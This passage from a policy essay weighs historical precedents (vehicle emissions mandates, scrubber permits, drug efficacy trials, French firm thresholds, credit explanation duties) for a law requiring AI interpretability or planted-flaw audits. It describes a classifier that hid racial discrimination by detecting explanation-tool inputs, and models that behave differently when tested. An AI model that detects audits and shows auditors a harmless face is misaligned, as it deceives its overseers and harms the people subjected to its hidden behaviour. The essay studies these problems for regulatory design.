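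Some of the benefits were unexpected, as hybrids and very clean petrol cars improved while battery cars stalled. In the Los Angeles Times article *State Takes Sharp Turn on Emissions*, Alan Lloyd, then the board's chair, said forcing technology had "absolutely" been worthwhile, but not in the way the board had hoped. Laboratories under pressure to explain their models might similarly produce better monitoring or simpler architectures instead of explanations, and a law that rewarded only one kind of interpretability would not recognize that progress.

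The board correctly expected battery cars to sell, but they took longer than it had planned. Plug-in vehicles made up 25.3% of new car sales in California in 2024, according to state figures in Center for Jobs' *Electric Vehicle Sales Stall Out*. That was 21 years after the original deadline for reaching 10%, and much of the improvement in batteries came from elsewhere.

Vergis and Mehta report that frequent changes to the targets also made investment fluctuate, and that some companies invested too much because they expected the original targets to last. An AI laboratory that had built an expensive auditing team would likewise feel cheated if the regulator abandoned the explainability test a month before the deadline. Resources for the Future's *California's Evolving Zero Emission Vehicle Program* suggests letting carmakers buy credits from the state at a fixed price when they cannot meet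 a target, which would cap their costs without changing the target. A regulator could similarly sell waivers to AI developers that fail the test.

The federal government may also override state regulators. UC Davis (2025) lists the revocation of California's waiver among recent federal actions that set back the state's goals. Beamer (2026) reports in *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards* that in September 2026 a court temporarily barred the EPA from requiring congressional approval of a decades-old exemption that lets the state set its own standards. Companies have less reason to invest in meeting a rule that a higher authority may cancel, and a state that required AI developers to prove they understand their models would run the same risk.

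### Power-plant scrubbers and the wrong kind of progress

From 1977, US law required most new coal plants to install a scrubber that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. A 1990 law replaced that requirement with tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton of the gas they emitted, and they could sell any permits they didn't use.

Tradable permits gave inventors a reason to develop scrubbers that removed more than 90% of emissions. Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber. Removing 95% instead of 90% cuts its emissions from 10,000 tons to 5,000. Under the 1977 rule, the plant gained nothing from the extra reduction. With permits at $100 a ton, roughly the price in the 1990s, it could earn $500,000 a year by selling the permits it no longer needed.

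Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, compared patents with the performance of 180 scrubbers. Inventors filed more patents before 1990 than afterwards, but the earlier patents made scrubbers cheaper to run without making them remove more pollution. The later patents also improved removal, and after four years a typical year's worth of them had raised it by about 1.6%. Of the scrubbers installed under the 1977 rule, 44% removed exactly 90% of the pollution and 17% removed more. In the 1990s, 73% removed at least 95%.

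A pass mark for interpretability would probably have the same effect as the 90% rule. If developers had to find 80% of planted flaws, they would work on reducing the cost of reaching 80% rather than on finding more. The law could encourage them to find more by relaxing the limits on a model's use as the detection rate rises, so that a developer that found 95% could sell its coding agent for more jobs than one that found 80%. Permit trading would not transfer well. It suits sulphur dioxide because a ton does similar damage whichever plant emits it, but one laboratory's well-understood model does not make another's any safer.

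Popp's result also shows that counting patents or papers can mislead. The totals alone would have suggested that the older rule was better for innovation. Similarly, if a new law were followed by a surge of interpretability papers, most of them could be about cheaper ways to pass the test.

A drawback of the permits was that they let plants comply without new technology. About 55% of the emission cuts in 1995 came from switching fuels, mostly to low-sulphur coal. AI developers would look for an equivalent, such as building a model just small enough to avoid the explainability requirement.

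Public money helped with scrubbers too. They turned out to be inexpensive, though industry had predicted that they would bankrupt power companies. Hart gives much of the credit to a research programme in which the EPA shared the cost of three pilot plants to test competing designs. The AI equivalent would be a government paying several outside teams to try rival auditing methods on the same frontier model.

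### Proof that drugs work

Before 1962, a US drug company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Companies often relied on testimonials from doctors. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. A better method, the randomised trial, already existed, but few companies used it. British researchers had published such a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948.

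The law turned controlled trials into routine practice. Congress did not spell out what a good trial was, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published detailed criteria only in 1970. Hubinger proposes roughly the same approach for AI, with a legal duty first and the exact test later. The FDA also had older drugs reviewed and found that about 1,050 of roughly 3,400 products did not work as their makers had said.

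In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 US drug amendments harmed patients more than they helped them. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. Peltzman used the earlier size of the market to estimate how many new drugs there would have been without the law, and attributed essentially the whole fall to it.

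Later critics found Peltzman's analysis too simple. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and in a plain count a minor variation counts equally with a breakthrough. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not have the same requirement in the 1960s. Drug research became less productive in Britain too, though the fall was smaller. The law therefore probably prevented some new drugs, but fewer than Peltzman estimated.

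Drug approval resembles an AI release test more closely than exhaust limits do, because a company must prove that a drug works before it can sell it. But the company doesn't have to show how the drug works, and the FDA has approved many drugs whose mechanism was unclear. The precedent therefore supports requiring good evidence before release more than it supports requiring an explanation, except where a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

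The FDA also had decades to build its expertise with the help of scientific advisers, according to a history of the agency by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, which Hart cites. AI regulators are starting with much smaller teams, and the technology they oversee changes every few months.

### Companies that stay just below a threshold

French companies with 50 or more employees face extra duties, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied firms just below that threshold. A firm with 45 employees may decide not to pursue a promising idea, because success would mean hiring ten people and taking on the extra duties.

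The researchers found a sharp drop in the share of innovating firms just below the threshold. Those firms also responded less when demand for their exports rose. Using an economic model fitted to the data, the researchers estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by a little over 5%. The loss was mainly in small improvements rather than radical inventions.

That figure does not apply to AI. The French rules affect many small firms and do not require them to invent anything, while the duties discussed here would cover a handful of very large developers. OpenAI will not cut its revenue below $500 million to avoid an audit. The threshold matters more for a start-up with $480 million in revenue, or for a developer that could stop training just short of 10^25 operations.

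Such a developer would lose little by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, and the regulator would not oversee a model almost as capable as those above the threshold. Giving the regulator the power to call in smaller models would discourage this, as would duties that increase in steps.

### Explanations on demand

Lenders and other users of automated decisions have for years had to give reasons for them, and this duty is the nearest precedent for an explainability requirement. It did prompt some research. Wachter and colleagues had the GDPR in mind when they proposed their method, which tells an applicant what would have changed the result. In 2018 FICO, whose credit scores most US lenders use, ran a public contest to explain predictions about home-equity loans. A team at Duke University entered a model simple enough to read in full, and it was about as accurate as the opaque ones.

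It is much harder to say how much research the law caused overall. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018. DARPA, the US military research agency, announced a large programme on explainable AI in August 2016 and funded about a dozen teams from 2017 to 2021. Companies were also adopting deep learning in those years, which gave researchers more opaque models to explain. Any or all of these three causes could explain a rise in the number of papers after 2016.

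LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, is hard to credit to either the law or the programme. It estimates which parts of an input mattered by making many small changes to the input and observing the output. Its inventors published it in February 2016, before the EU had adopted the GDPR or DARPA had announced its programme, and they presented it mainly as a way to help people decide whether to trust a model. DARPA's funding is easier to link to particular results than the law is, because DARPA paid named teams for set work. The law probably contributed by creating customers for methods that researchers were already developing.

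The evidence that the duties produced formulaic reasons is better. US regulators publish a sample refusal notice with a list of common reasons for lenders to tick. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had to warn lenders not to tick the closest item when the real reason was missing from the list. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" answer in Austria was no more informative.

Explanations that a tool produces after the fact can also be false. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminated by race on real people but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial inputs that explanation tools create. The tools then reported the harmless rule. Anyone with access to the model and a motive to deceive could do this. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way, with software that detected the test and reduced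 emissions while it ran.

Lenders can usually meet these duties by rerunning a model, so they have little need to pay for research into its internals. Requiring refusal notices for another forty years would therefore not have produced natural language autoencoders.

### Scoring interpretability

Hart lists 12 conditions that make companies more likely to respond to a rule by innovating, and stresses that no combination guarantees it. Four matter most in the cases above: a measurable target, a plausible technical route, credible penalties and room for adjustment. The scores in the table are judgements of how strongly each of the four was present for two possible AI requirements as of late 2026, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong).

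| Condition | Lesson from earlier rules | Finding planted flaws | Explaining a whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | Grams per mile gave carmakers a clear goal | 1 | 0 |
| Plausible technical route | Catalysts were nearly ready in 1970; cheap batteries were not in 1990 | 1 | 0 |
| Credible penalties | Chrysler may have held back because it doubted enforcement | 1 | 0 |
| Room for adjustment | One-year suspensions worked better than repeated rewriting | 2 | 1 |

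A regulator can check what share of planted flaws auditors find, but no one can offer a comparable measure for a complete explanation. This measure scores only 1 because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so a developer that finds 90% of them may still miss an important natural flaw. By contrast, a carmaker that met the emissions limit in grams per mile without cheating had made a cleaner car.

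Explainability technology looks more like batteries in 1990 than catalysts in 1970. Auditors have quickly found a goal planted in a model by searching its training data, but automated auditors without that data usually miss such goals. Progress since 2024 has been fast enough to rule out a score of 0. Researchers might find the equivalent of a catalytic converter within two years, or still be waiting in 15, as California's experts expected to be in 1995.

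European officials can already fine AI developers and restrict their models, so developers would believe a threat to enforce a planted-flaw test once the test was law. They would not believe a threat to block every model they could not fully explain, because all of them would fail that requirement at the same time.

A planted-flaw test is the easiest requirement to adjust. The regulator can raise the required detection rate a few points at a time, and change the kinds of flaw without changing the law. A duty to explain everything allows fewer intermediate standards, though a regulator could permit a larger error at first.

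Several of Hart's other conditions favour AI. He expects companies to innovate more when they have money to spare, already spend heavily on research and face some competition, and the leading laboratories meet all three conditions. He also found that fear of companies moving abroad is often exaggerated, because multinationals tend to build for the strictest large market. Regulators' expertise is the weakest condition here. He thinks officials must know an industry well enough to challenge what companies tell them, but the EU's evaluation unit is still small.

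A regulator's expertise matters most when a developer asks for more time. In the early 1970s, the EPA could test Honda's engine and see that Detroit's carmakers were exaggerating. An AI regulator could similarly give the same planted flaws to an outside team before deciding on a delay. If the outsiders found them, that would disprove the developer's claim that nobody could. If they did not, the regulator could suspend the requirement for a single year, limit the model's use in the meantime, and leave any longer delay to the legislature.
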